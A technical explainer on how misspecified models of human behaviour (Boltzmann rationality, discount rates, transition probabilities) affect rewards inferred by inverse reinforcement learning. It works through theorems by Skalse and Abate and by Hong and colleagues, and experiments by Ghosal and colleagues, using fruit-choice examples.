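Potential shaping is harmless only at the discount rate used to define it, and next-state redistribution is harmless only under the given transition probabilities. Even if the human model is correct, choices made in one environment can't rule out that the inferred reward differs from the true one in either of these ways.

In the surprise bag example, a learner that has seen only Ada's choices could conclude that cherries from the bag are worth −1,000 and plums 1,005, because the average is still 2.5. If the shop raises the chance of cherries from 50% to 51%, the bag's true value rises to 2.51, but the learner would value it at −17.55 and give her turnips instead.

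Two reward functions can also give a route the same value at one discount factor but different values at another. Adding 90 to the reward for entering the park and subtracting 100 from the reward for reaching the shop from there leaves the park route's value unchanged at γ = 0.9. But if the learner plans with the changed rewards at γ = 0.85, it values the park route at 13.5 instead of the correct 8.5, and so prefers it to the road, which is worth 10.

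Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard human models, for any observed behaviour and any new transition function, some pair of reward functions that fit the behaviour are at a STARC distance of 1 from each other under the new transition function. The same holds for any new discount rate, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next. Either change can be arbitrarily small.

This is a worst case, and the smaller the change, the more extreme the rewards have to be. An algorithm that favours small or simple rewards might never assign −1,000 to a bag of cherries. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For example, rewards that depend only on the state and the action can't differ by next-state redistribution alone. But the true reward must satisfy the restriction too, and this restriction would be false for Ada, who cares what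 is in the bag. It would be more natural to assume that cherries are worth the same to her wherever they come from. The learner could then use her direct choices between cherries and plums.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, include the intended use of a reward in their definition of error. The learner that infers (3, 0, 2) loses nothing if its task is to pick Ada's favourite food, but it loses 2 if it must plan for a day without cherries. If its task is to estimate how much she prefers plums to turnips, it is off by 4. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. They also calculate that loss, which shows whether the data are good enough for the task. The calculation assumes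 that the true reward is among those that fit, but a wrong model of the human can exclude it.

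## Which departures from Boltzmann behaviour do little harm?

A false human model does no harm if it leads the learner to a reward equivalent to the true one. In 2023 Skalse and Abate worked out which false models meet this condition for each of the three standard human models. They considered two rewards equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a second definition, the same policy ordering. Their analysis assumes unlimited data.

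### The key lemma

As before, the learner assumes the map f from reward to policy, the true map is g, and the learner returns a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Say that f *tolerates* g if R′ is always equivalent to R, whatever the true reward R is. The lemma is that f tolerates g exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

for some alteration t that turns every reward into an equivalent one. In other words, the person must behave as the learner's model would predict for a harmlessly altered reward.

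To prove the lemma, first suppose that g(R) = f(t(R)). The learner then returns t(R) or another reward that produces the same policy under f, and either is equivalent to R. Conversely, if every inference is harmless, let t(R) be the reward that the learner infers when the true reward is R. Then t is a harmless alteration, and f(t(R)) = g(R) by construction. The lemma requires that f never gives the same policy for two rewards that aren't equivalent, because otherwise the learner could infer a reward that isn't equivalent to the true one even with a correct model. It also requires that f can produce every policy that g can.

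We can therefore find the errors that a model tolerates by listing the harmless alterations to the reward and checking which of them change the behaviour the model predicts. Three alterations preserve the policy ordering: potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling. A Boltzmann-rational person's choices depend only on the differences between action values in the same state. Potential shaping shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount, and next-state redistribution leaves them unchanged, so neither affects behaviour. Scaling the reward changes behaviour in the same way as scaling β. A wrong β is therefore the only error that a Boltzmann learner tolerates if the reward it infers must order policies correctly.

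The same argument applies to the maximal causal entropy model, with its weight α in place of β. The optimality model tolerates no departures, because it predicts only which actions are best, and an alteration that preserves the optimal policies can't change that prediction.

| Learner's model | Finds the right optimal policies if the person... | Finds the right policy ordering if the person... |
|---|---|---|
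| Optimality | takes exactly the optimal actions | (not in general, even if the model is true) |
| Boltzmann rationality | takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | is Boltzmann-rational with any β |
| Maximal causal entropy | (no simple description) | maximises causal entropy with any weight |

None of these models tolerates a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities.

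In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate argue that other sensible models should also tolerate a wrong scale. Suppose a model's predictions change smoothly with the reward but don't depend on its scale. Shrinking any reward towards zero then leaves the predicted policy unchanged, so it must be the policy predicted for a reward of zero. The model would predict the same policy for every reward, which makes it useless. The predictions of a smooth and useful model must therefore depend on scale for at least some rewards. Since scale doesn't affect the policy ordering, the lemma implies that the model can tolerate an error in scale.

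### Five ways of choosing between three foods

Suppose Ada again chooses between cherries, plums and turnips, worth 3, 2 and 0 to her, and the learner assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The table shows the rewards the learner infers from five kinds of behaviour. Only the differences between rewards matter, so the reward for turnips is fixed at 0.

| Ada's behaviour | Cherries | Plums | Turnips | Inferred rewards | Optimal policy | Policy ordering | STARC distance |
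|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 3, 2, 0 | Right | Right | 0 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | 1.5, 1, 0 | Right | Right | 0 |
| Often mistakes plums for cherries | 50% | 45% | 5% | 2.30, 2.20, 0 | Right | Wrong | 0.15 |
| Often grabs the turnips by the door | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.69, −1.10, 0 | Right | Wrong | 0.63 |
| Usually takes plums from habit | 40% | 55% | 5% | 2.08, 2.40, 0 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.23 |

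When Ada often mistakes plums for cherries, the learner still correctly infers that she likes cherries best, but it underestimates by how much. Given a choice between certain plums and an 80% chance of cherries (with turnips otherwise), it chooses the plums, even though the gamble is worth more by her true values (2.4 against 2).

The learner that watches Ada grab turnips finds the right optimal policy, even though the STARC distance between its inferred reward and her true reward is 0.63. The learner that watches her act out of habit gets the optimal policy wrong at a distance of only 0.23. A learner that assumes optimality would conclude in all five cases that she likes the three foods equally.

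The guarantee on optimal policies covers many kinds of error. It covers Ada's 2% lapses, for example, because she still takes the better option most often. But the guarantee is fairly weak, because a Boltzmann learner always ranks the most frequent action highest, and a program that copied that action would do just as well without inferring any reward. The guarantee also doesn't extend to choices the person hasn't made, such as a gamble on a bag of cherries.

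People also break the condition in familiar ways. The demonstrators who sat idle while thinking did so more often than they took the best action. Even a person who fits another standard model, maximum causal entropy, can break it. Suppose Ada fits this model with α = 1, and the park on her way to the shop has four paths instead of two. The bonus for randomness raises the value of the park route from 9 to 10.25, so she takes it 56% of the time, even though the road earns more reward (10 against 9). A Boltzmann learner therefore concludes that the park route is better.

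The reverse mistake is also possible. Suppose Ada is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and enjoys entering the park enough to make that route worth 10.5. She takes it 62% of the time. A learner that assumes causal entropy and knows the value of the shop attributes most of this to the number of paths. It infers that the park route is worth only 9.25, so it sends her down the road.

### β must be the same everywhere

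Skalse and Abate's result on the policy ordering holds even if β depends on the person's whole reward function. For example, someone with more at stake overall might be more careful. But the result requires β to be the same in every state.

Suppose Ada passes a quiet farm stall on some days and a crowded station kiosk on others. The stall offers a bag of apples worth 1 to her, and she has time to think, so her β is 2. The kiosk offers a bag of berries worth 2 to her, but she is in a rush, so her β is 0.5. She takes the apples 88% of the time and the berries 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 in both places infers that the apples are worth 2 and the berries 1.

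The learner correctly infers that each bag is better than nothing, so it finds the optimal policy for the stall and the kiosk. But it ranks the two bags in the wrong order, so if it can fetch her only one, it fetches the apples. Watching her longer at the stall and the kiosk wouldn't help, because her behaviour there is exactly what the learner's model predicts for someone who prefers apples.

A similar problem arises when a learner pools data from several people. Suppose two people both value a small bag at 1 and a large bag at 4, but one has a β of 2 and the other a β of 0.5. The learner would infer the right ratio between the bags from either person's data alone. If it combines equal amounts of data from both and assumes a β of 1, it infers values of 1.11 and 2.76, a ratio of about 2.5 instead of 4. No single β can correct the ratio, because the average of two Boltzmann curves with different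 βs isn't a Boltzmann curve.

Developers face this problem when they train language models on many annotators' comparisons of the models' answers. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a common remedy is to give each annotator a separate β. This would fix the pooled example but not the apples and berries example, because each annotator's β would still be the same in every context. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead lets β vary with the annotator's circumstances and fall to zero or below. An annotator with a negative β tends to choose the worse answer, so a learner that assumes a positive β would infer the opposite of the true preferences.

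*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* argues that β should vary between individual responses. If a learner lowers β for every question that tends to provoke a bias, it also discounts the answers of people who avoided the bias.

If β can vary freely, however, the learner can't separate it from the size of the reward using only Ada's choices at the stall. It needs other evidence, such as a direct choice between apples and berries.

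### A wrong β with limited data

In the theorem, a constant but wrong β is harmless because the learner can offset it by rescaling the reward. It can do harm when data is limited, when the learner has a prior belief about the reward, or when it uses several kinds of evidence.

Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, equally likely at first: Ada prefers cherries to plums by 1, or plums to cherries by 1. Each choice multiplies the odds that she prefers the chosen fruit by e^β. If she picks plums once by mistake, a learner that assumes β = 1 assigns a 73% probability to her preferring plums, and one that assumes β = 5 assigns 99.3%. Neither learner can offset a wrong β by inferring a stronger or weaker preference, because the size of the preference is fixed in advance.

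When the evidence is mixed, a wrong β can also change the learner's conclusion. Suppose Ada makes three hurried choices with β = 0.5, all for plums, and two careful ones with β = 3, both for cherries. The correct odds are e^(6 − 1.5), or 90 to 1, in favour of cherries. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout gives all five choices equal weight, so it favours plums.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a wrong β matters, using a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles with a reward for each of four colours. The learner chose among 1,000 candidate rewards, all scaled to the same length so that it couldn't offset the wrong β by rescaling. It received five pieces of feedback, all of one type: demonstrations of a route, comparisons between two routes, or decisions about when to stop a moving robot.

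One version of the learner assumed β = 1. Another estimated β beforehand from a simulated person who pursued four known rewards and gave five pieces of feedback on each. A third was given the true β. When the simulated person was very noisy, the learner that used the estimate did much better than the one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as the one that used the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, which hardly affected the regret but made the inferred rewards less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues explain that a high β makes the learner trust mistakes too much. Under the true reward, the probability that a person picks an option worse than the best by some gap is at most exp(−β × gap). When Ada picks plums over cherries, with a gap of 1, this limit is 37% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5, so at the higher β a single slip makes the true reward look very unlikely.

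They also argue that it is safe to assume a low β even if the person never errs, because the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β. This is false as stated, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If Ada always picks cherries from the three foods, the reward (3, 0, 0) makes her choices more probable than the true (3, 2, 0). Only the experiments and the argument about trusting mistakes therefore support the advice to guess low when β is uncertain. That advice is also less safe when the size of the reward isn't fixed, because a learner that underestimates β infers rewards that are too large.

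#### People with systematic biases

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who aren't Boltzmann-rational for any β. Some were short-sighted, some paid too much attention to the most intense moments, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Estimating β from their demonstrations helped with the first two biases but not the third.

In one test, the simulated person was short-sighted and also focused on intense moments. A regret of 0 is the best possible, and a regret of 1 is no better than acting at random.

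| Learner | Regret (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Assumes β = 1 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Estimates β | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| Knows the biases exactly | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

Estimating β removed most of the regret here, even though the Boltzmann model was still wrong. A plausible reason is that short-sighted people respond less to differences in long-term value, so their choices look like those of a less reliable person. With a lower β, the learner treats such choices as weaker evidence about the reward, but β can't represent the direction of the bias.

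A Boltzmann model can fit a person's behaviour well without identifying the reward. When the person was extremely short-sighted, some Boltzmann policies came very close to the person's policy, and the estimated β hardly changed across rewards. The learner that assumed Boltzmann behaviour still did worse than one that knew the bias, because nearly all the candidate rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well.

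#### Choosing what to ask

When a learner can choose between types of feedback, β also affects which type it requests. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low and less informative when it was high, even if both types of feedback had the same β. A very noisy demonstrator can do many things that reveal little, whereas a comparison limits the person to two well-chosen options.

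In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping decisions, and using the correct values mattered most when the learner was choosing what to ask. In another, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, but the learner assumed 10 for all three. Using the correct values to interpret the answers mattered more in that case.

They then tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They made demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. Comparisons had no time limit. The learner estimated β from four of the rewards and was tested on the fifth. Using the estimated β instead of assuming β = 1 improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and especially the results when the learner chose what to ask (p = 0.0001). It made no significant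 difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

This is modest evidence. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values are too small if the test treated the trials as independent. Estimating β this way also requires people to adopt a known goal, in this case rewards shown on the screen, and they may be more or less careful with goals of their own.

### When the reward can't fit every behaviour

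The guarantee on optimal policies assumes that some reward function can explain any pattern of behaviour exactly. Researchers often restrict the reward to a weighted sum of features, such as distance, hills and scenery. Skalse and Abate say that such restrictions largely don't affect their results. But their definition still requires the restricted rewards to fit the behaviour exactly, which a weighted sum of a few features usually can't do when the noise model is wrong.

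Suppose that, in the apples and berries example, a shop sometimes offers Ada both bags, and her β there is 1, so she picks the berries 73% of the time. She now takes the best option most often in all three places. If the learner can give apples a different reward in each place, it fits all three rates exactly and gets every choice right. But if it assumes that a bag is worth the same everywhere, it has only two numbers to fit three rates. When the choice between the two bags is a tenth as common as each of the others, the maximum-likelihood values are 1.70 for apples and 1.19 for berries. The learner then gives Ada apples when both are on offer, although it has seen her usually choose berries in that situation.

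An older result in statistics is more encouraging. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which a wrong noise distribution changes only the scale of the estimated weights. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved a general version. Let x be the difference in features between two options and w the true weights, so that w·x is the difference in reward. The person's choice may depend on x only through w·x, but the curve that links the two can have any shape. The estimated weights are then proportional to w if three conditions hold:

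- The fitting method minimises a convex loss, as maximum likelihood does with the Boltzmann formula.
- The expected loss has a proper minimum.
- For every set of weights b, the average of b·x among choices with the same w·x is a linear function of w·x.

The last condition holds if the features are jointly normal or have any other elliptically symmetric distribution. The condition helps because, for any candidate weights b, some rescaled copy of w then fits at least as well. Replacing b·x with its average among choices with the same true difference w·x can't worsen the expected fit, because the loss is convex, and under the condition this average is a multiple of w·x plus a constant. The multiple is positive if better options are always more likely to be chosen.

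This explains why, despite Ada's lapses, the learner inferred the right ratio between her two cherry bags, worth 4 and 8, when all three kinds of choice were equally common. Two of the three have a true difference of 4. Taking the small bag over nothing gains her a small bag, and taking the large bag over the small one gains her a large bag but loses her a small one. Her average gain across the two is no small bags and half a large bag. Taking the large bag over nothing has a difference of 8 and gains her one large bag, exactly twice that average, so the condition holds. When direct choices between the bags were twenty times rarer, the average gain at a difference of 4 was about 0.9 small bags and 0.05 large ones. That is not half the gain at a difference of 8, so the condition failed, and the inferred ratio fell from 2 to 1.56.

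Real data rarely have the required symmetry. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, quotes Ruud's admission that the key assumption is "too restrictive to be generally applicable". When this assumption fails, even the ratios between the weights can be wrong. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, derived a limit on the resulting bias for least squares regression, a common method.

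Cramer's simulations used two independent, bell-shaped features, which satisfy Li and Duan's symmetry condition. Both features had a true weight of 1, and Cramer fitted the Boltzmann curve to 3,000 yes-or-no choices at a time. The average estimate was 0.96 when the noise was also bell-shaped and 0.84 when it took only two values. The estimates for the two features were almost identical, so their ratio stayed about right. Cramer concludes that this kind of analysis is quite robust, but the simulations don't show what happens when the symmetry condition fails.

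The result also fails when the model ignores variation in the amount of noise. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, simulated people whose noise levels differed and fitted a model with a single level. The true weights were −2 and 1. With five options, 1,000 people and the largest differences in noise, the fitted weights centred on −0.97 and 0.92. They were almost equal in size, although the first feature should have counted twice as much as the second. The signs were still right, and Guggisberg proves that they can be recovered under mild conditions. A learner may therefore know which features people like and dislike, but not how they would trade one against another.

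Li and Duan's theorem also covers only choices whose values are weighted sums of fixed, known features. In a problem with several steps, the value of an action depends on the best later choices, which can change with the weights. If Ada starts to care more about scenery, she may take a different path through the park, which would change the features of "going to the park". The theorem therefore applies directly to her choices between bags, but not to her choice of route.

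## Can a tiny error in the human model produce a huge error in the reward?

Ada's 2% lapses nearly halved the inferred value of a large bag of cherries. Four theorems show that the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the assumed human model is arbitrarily close to the truth. The proofs use quite different constructions, and some of the bad cases are much less likely than others.

### A habit in exactly the wrong place

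Hong and colleagues consider continuous actions, such as how far to turn a tap. Suppose Ada sets her shower anywhere from 0 (cold) to 1 (hot), and her reward for setting a is

$$r(a;\theta) = a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$$

This is highest at a = θ, so the unknown parameter θ is her favourite setting. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and has seen her take one shower, with the setting at 0.99.

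With continuous actions, a model assigns each setting a probability density, and maximum likelihood selects the θ for which the observed setting has the highest density. The density at 0.99 is 1.57 if Ada likes hot showers (θ near 1) and 0.59 if she likes cold ones (θ near 0). The learner therefore infers that θ is close to 1.

But Ada likes cold showers. She behaves just as the model predicts for someone with θ near 0, except that she is three times as likely to choose a setting within 0.0005 of 0.99. This habit raises the density there to 1.76. If the learner's model included the habit, a taste for cold showers would explain the observation better than a taste for hot ones (1.76 against 1.57). Because the model omits it, the learner's estimate of θ is off by almost the whole range.

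The assumed model is still very close to the truth, because the habit affects an interval only 0.001 wide. The KL divergence between Ada's behaviour and the prediction is about 0.0008. If the interval were a thousand times narrower, the divergence would be about a thousand times smaller, but the density at 0.99 would be the same and so would the mistake. (In the paper, the observed action is exactly 1 and the habit multiplies the density by a billion. A factor of 3 is enough, and 0.99 works better because the formula gives a reward of 0 at a = 1 for every θ below 1.)

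Hong and colleagues prove a general version for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model π̃ and any data set. Let θ̃ be the parameters that the learner infers. However small ε is, there is a person with true parameters θ\* and true behaviour π\* such that

$$\sup_{\theta,\,s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta)\big) < \varepsilon$$

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sup_{\theta,\,\theta'}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$$

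The first line means that the assumed model is accurate in every state and for every possible reward. The second means that the squared error in the parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. The proof builds the person in four steps:

1. Fit the assumed model to the data, which gives θ̃.
2. Choose a θ\* far from θ̃.
3. Let the person follow the assumed model for every reward except θ\*. At θ\*, raise the density in an interval of width δ around each observed action, until θ\* explains the data best.
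4. With n observations the intervals have a total width of at most nδ, and the divergence shrinks along with that width. Make δ small enough to bring it below ε.

The factor of one half is slightly too strong. If θ ranges from 0 to 1 and the learner estimates 0.5, the true value is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. In general, the construction guarantees an error of only about a quarter of the maximum, which is still large.

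Hong and colleagues doubt that this case occurs in practice, for two reasons. First, the construction is adversarial, because it puts the person's habit at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Second, the data are unrepresentative. The theorem requires every observed action to be the person's most likely one, which is meant to exclude unlucky samples, but with continuous actions this excludes very little. The density of Ada's choices is highest around 0.99, but she sets the tap within that interval only about once in 570 showers. Her other showers would soon move the estimate back towards cold.

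Both reasons are convincing. People do have favourite settings, such as round numbers on a thermostat, but if Ada chose one often enough to fill the data, that choice would have a high probability and the divergence would no longer be tiny. The construction also fails when there are few options. The most likely of ten options has a probability of at least 10%, and if the assumed model gives that option only a third of its true probability, the KL divergence is at least 0.046.

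The result also depends on how we measure the error in the human model. KL divergence averages over all settings, so a narrow spike barely changes it. A measure based on the largest ratio between the two densities would reflect a factor of 3 however narrow the interval was. Hong and colleagues note a similar contrast in Bayesian statistics. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, while Sprungk showed that inference is stable when the distance between models is measured differently.

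### Choices that are almost a coin toss

Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward stays accurate whenever the human model is slightly wrong. The true model g is a small perturbation of the assumed model f if, for every reward, the two models produce policies that differ by at most δ. They prove that the reward error stays within ε for every such g if and only if, under f, any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart.

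To prove this, suppose the condition holds. The learner returns a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Since g(R) is within δ of f(R), so is f(R′), and by the condition R′ must be within ε of R. Suppose instead that the condition fails, so that two rewards more than ε apart produce policies within δ of each other. Imagine a person who follows the model except that with the first reward she acts as the model predicts for the second, and vice versa. Her behaviour is always within δ of the prediction, but the learner mistakes each of the two rewards for the other.

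Skalse and Abate then prove that no continuous model meets the condition for any ε below 1 if we measure reward error by STARC distance. A model is continuous if a slight change in the reward changes the policy only slightly, as in both Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy. The problem arises with rewards close to zero. Ada takes a bag of cherries 50.25% of the time if it is worth +0.01 to her, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth −0.01. These two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1, the maximum. If the true value is −0.01 but Ada reaches for whatever is on the counter half a percentage point more often than the model predicts, the learner will wrongly infer that she likes cherries.

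Ada loses only 0.01 a day from this mistake, and her behaviour contains very little evidence either way. The standard error of a rate near 50% is 0.5/√n after n choices. Separating 50.25% from 50% by two standard errors requires 0.0025 = 2 × 0.5/√n, so the learner needs 160,000 choices, even with a correct human model. Skalse and Abate note that their definition of a perturbation also covers the error from estimating a policy from a sample, so part of this theorem is about limited data.

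The problem also arises with things that Ada cares about a lot. We can infer only the product of β and the value from her choices, so a value of 0.01 at β = 1 looks the same as a value of 10 at β = 0.001. Suppose she must choose between two pension funds. One would leave her much better off, but the brochures are so confusing that she picks almost at random. If people also tend to pick whichever fund is listed first, that tendency could easily outweigh the small effect of what they want.

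Very large data sets make this worse. With 100 million choices, the standard error is 0.005 percentage points, so a bias of half a percentage point would equal 100 standard errors. A learner that assumed its human model was exact would mistake this bias for a preference and be extremely confident in the wrong answer.

#### Why excluding tiny rewards doesn't help

It seems natural to exclude rewards close to zero, for example by requiring every reward function to have the same length. Skalse and Abate show that this doesn't avoid the theorem. Potential shaping can make a reward function as long as we like without affecting the policy ordering. In a single choice, it adds the same amount to both options. So take these two reward functions:

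- Cherries 100.005, nothing 99.995
- Cherries 99.995, nothing 100.005

Both have a length of about 141, so neither is close to zero. The options still differ by only 0.01 in each, in opposite directions, so the STARC distance is 1 and the choice rates are 50.25% and 49.75%, as before.

Requiring rewards to have a minimum length after the first step of STARC, which removes potential shaping, would exclude this pair. Suppose the learner knows that Ada likes or dislikes cherries by at least 1. She then takes them at least 73% of the time if she likes them and at most 27% of the time if she dislikes them. A bias would have to raise that rate by 46 percentage points to make even the weakest possible dislike look like a liking.

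The learner would also need an upper limit. With a cherry reward of 3,000, Ada almost always takes cherries, whether plums are worth 2,000 and turnips 0 or the reverse, although these two reward functions are 0.65 apart. With both limits, the Boltzmann model withstands small enough perturbations in any finite environment, because different standardised rewards give different Boltzmann policies, and a continuous one-to-one map on a closed, bounded set has a continuous inverse. But the person's actual rewards have to fall within the limits, and most people are close to indifferent about many things.

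### A slightly wrong discount rate

Skalse and Abate's other two negative theorems concern mistakes that almost any learner will make in practice. One is using a slightly wrong discount rate. They cite many studies of how people discount future rewards, whose estimates vary widely, and note that reinforcement learning researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

The paper's example has three states and one decision, whether to go straight to the destination or make a detour. This is Ada's walk to the shop if we treat the park as having a single path. Suppose that her true discount rate is 0.96, the shop is worth 10 by either route, and she gets nothing for entering the park. The road is then worth 10 and the park route 0.96 × 10 = 9.6, so with β = 1 she takes the road 60% of the time. The learner assumes a discount rate of 0.95. Given that the shop is worth 10 by road, it must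 find rewards that make the park route worth 9.6 at that rate. The table shows Ada's true reward, followed by two solutions.

| Reward function | Entering the park | Reaching the shop from the park | Park route at 0.95 | Park route at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Inferred, simple | 0.1 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| Inferred, extreme | −949.9 | 1,010 | 9.6 | 19.7 |

To turn the simple solution into the extreme one, we add 1,000 units of reward to the second step and subtract 950 from the first. At a rate of 0.95, the extra 1,000 is worth 950 one step earlier, so the changes cancel and the learner can't distinguish the two solutions. At a rate of 0.96, the extra 1,000 is worth 960, so the value of the detour rises by 10. If the developers later correct the rate to 0.96, a learner with the extreme solution will send Ada through the park every day.

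This is potential shaping again. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the resulting ambiguity back to economics research by Magnac and Thesmar.

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every human model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, including all three standard models. If the discount rate assumed in such a model differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to have a STARC error below 0.5, which is a large error. The theorem requires only that actions have some effect on what happens next in the environment.

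To see where the 0.5 comes from, take a reward function that consists only of shaping, say −0.95 for entering the park and +1 for then reaching the shop. At a rate of 0.95 it makes the detour worth exactly 0. At 0.96 it makes it worth +0.01, and the opposite reward function makes it worth −0.01. A person who discounts at 0.95 behaves identically under both, but at 0.96 they are at a STARC distance of 1. There are then two cases, depending on the rate at which we compare the inferred reward with the true one:

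- If this isn't the rate the learner assumes, the learner can't distinguish two rewards that are opposites at the rate that counts, so its error can be as large as 1.
- If it is the rate the learner assumes, it can't be the person's true rate. Two people with opposite rewards, as judged at the learner's rate, can then behave identically. The learner must give the same answer for both of them, and no answer can be closer than 0.5 to both.

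The first case is the same ambiguity that arises when the discount rate changes, and it would remain even with a perfect human model.

The theorem also evaluates both rewards at a single rate, so it leaves out a case where the mistake does no harm. Suppose the Boltzmann learner uses the wrong rate, 0.95, both to interpret Ada's behaviour and to plan her walk through the same streets. Under either solution in the table, it values the park route at 9.6 and sends her down the road, which is what she wants. The two mistakes cancel because the inferred reward has to reproduce her choices at the wrong rate, and her most frequent action is her best one. The mistake does harm when the learner uses the reward with a different rate or in a different place, and that kind of reuse is the main reason to infer a reward at all.

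Few algorithms would return the extreme solution when a reward of 0.1 for the park fits equally well. The extreme solution implies that Ada hates entering the park and then loves reaching the shop, but only if she came through the park. It also needs larger rewards as the error in the assumed rate shrinks. If the true rate is 0.96 and the assumed rate is 0.95, you have to move just over 30 units of reward to reverse the learner's choice. If the assumed rate is 0.959, you have to move about 390.

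Over long delays, a small error in the discount factor can matter even when the rewards are ordinary. Suppose Ada is working towards a reward worth 100 to her that is 50 steps away. At her true discount factor of 0.96, it is worth 13.0 now. A learner that assumes 0.95 must infer a reward of 169 to explain the same effort, because the error of about 1% per step compounds over 50 steps. If the learner later offers her a choice between this reward and another at the same distance, it will overrate the first by 69%, unless it has overestimated both by the same proportion.

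### A slightly wrong idea of what actions do

The last theorem gives the same result for the transition function. If the learner assumes the wrong transition probabilities for even one action in one state, it can't guarantee a STARC error below 0.5. This holds for any human model that is unaffected by next-state redistribution, which Skalse and Abate expect to be true of almost every sensible model.

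The surprise bag example uses the same construction. Extreme rewards for cherries and plums gave the bag the right average value when the chance of cherries was 50%, but a badly wrong one when it was 51%.

Skalse and Abate also give an example without large rewards. A person moves around a square grid by aiming up, down, left or right. The edges wrap round, so that someone who walks off the top reappears at the bottom. The floor is slippery. A person who aims right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with a probability of one third, and the other three directions work in the same way. The learner believes that the floor is dry and that people always move exactly where they aim. Here are two reward functions with the property that the example needs:

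| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, aiming right earns an average of 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Aiming left earns −1 under both, and aiming up or down earns 0, so the two rewards produce identical behaviour. On a dry floor, aiming right earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second, so the two rewards are exact opposites.

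Suppose the person has the second reward and mostly aims to the right. The learner assumes a dry floor, so it infers that she likes stepping to the right. If it then guides her across a dry floor, it takes her straight right, and she loses 1 with every step.

Skalse and Abate call this example somewhat less artificial than the general construction. The second reward is still peculiar, because it implies that the person enjoys skidding diagonally to the right and dislikes going straight there. The grid also differs from the learner's model in every state, so the error isn't tiny. With a tiny error, the rewards would have to be extreme again.

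For ordinary rewards, a small mistake about the chances usually does little harm. If cherries are worth 3 to Ada and plums 2, an error of one percentage point in the chance of cherries changes the value of a surprise bag by 0.01. Large mistakes are more dangerous, as with the person who walked to a closed café because they didn't know the opening hours. Some algorithms try to allow for this kind of mismatch. Skalse and Abate also cite a finding by Freedman, Shah and Dragan that being wrong about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic.

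### What a worst case leaves open

By Skalse and Abate's definition, a single pair of rewards is enough to show that a human model isn't robust, even if the learner would be right about nearly everyone. Their theorems prove that certain guarantees are impossible, but not that large errors are common. They draw the rather strong conclusion that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences in the real world. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites them together with Hong and colleagues for the claim that reward inference can be highly brittle. "Can be" is the right wording because Hong and colleagues think their own negative result is unlikely to arise in practice.

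In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate show that making the learner prefer simple rewards doesn't restore the guarantee lost in the theorems about discount rates and transitions if the true reward could be anything. A learner that always picks the simple reward will be wrong about the rare person who has the extreme one. Assumptions about the person don't help on their own either, because for every true reward, however ordinary, some extreme reward fits the same behaviour, and the learner might pick it.

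The two assumptions can help if we make them together, so that the true reward and the inferred one both come from the same restricted set. For example, two reward functions that each reward only a single transition can't differ by potential shaping, so the theorem about discount rates no longer applies. But this restriction rarely fits people, because most want more than one thing.

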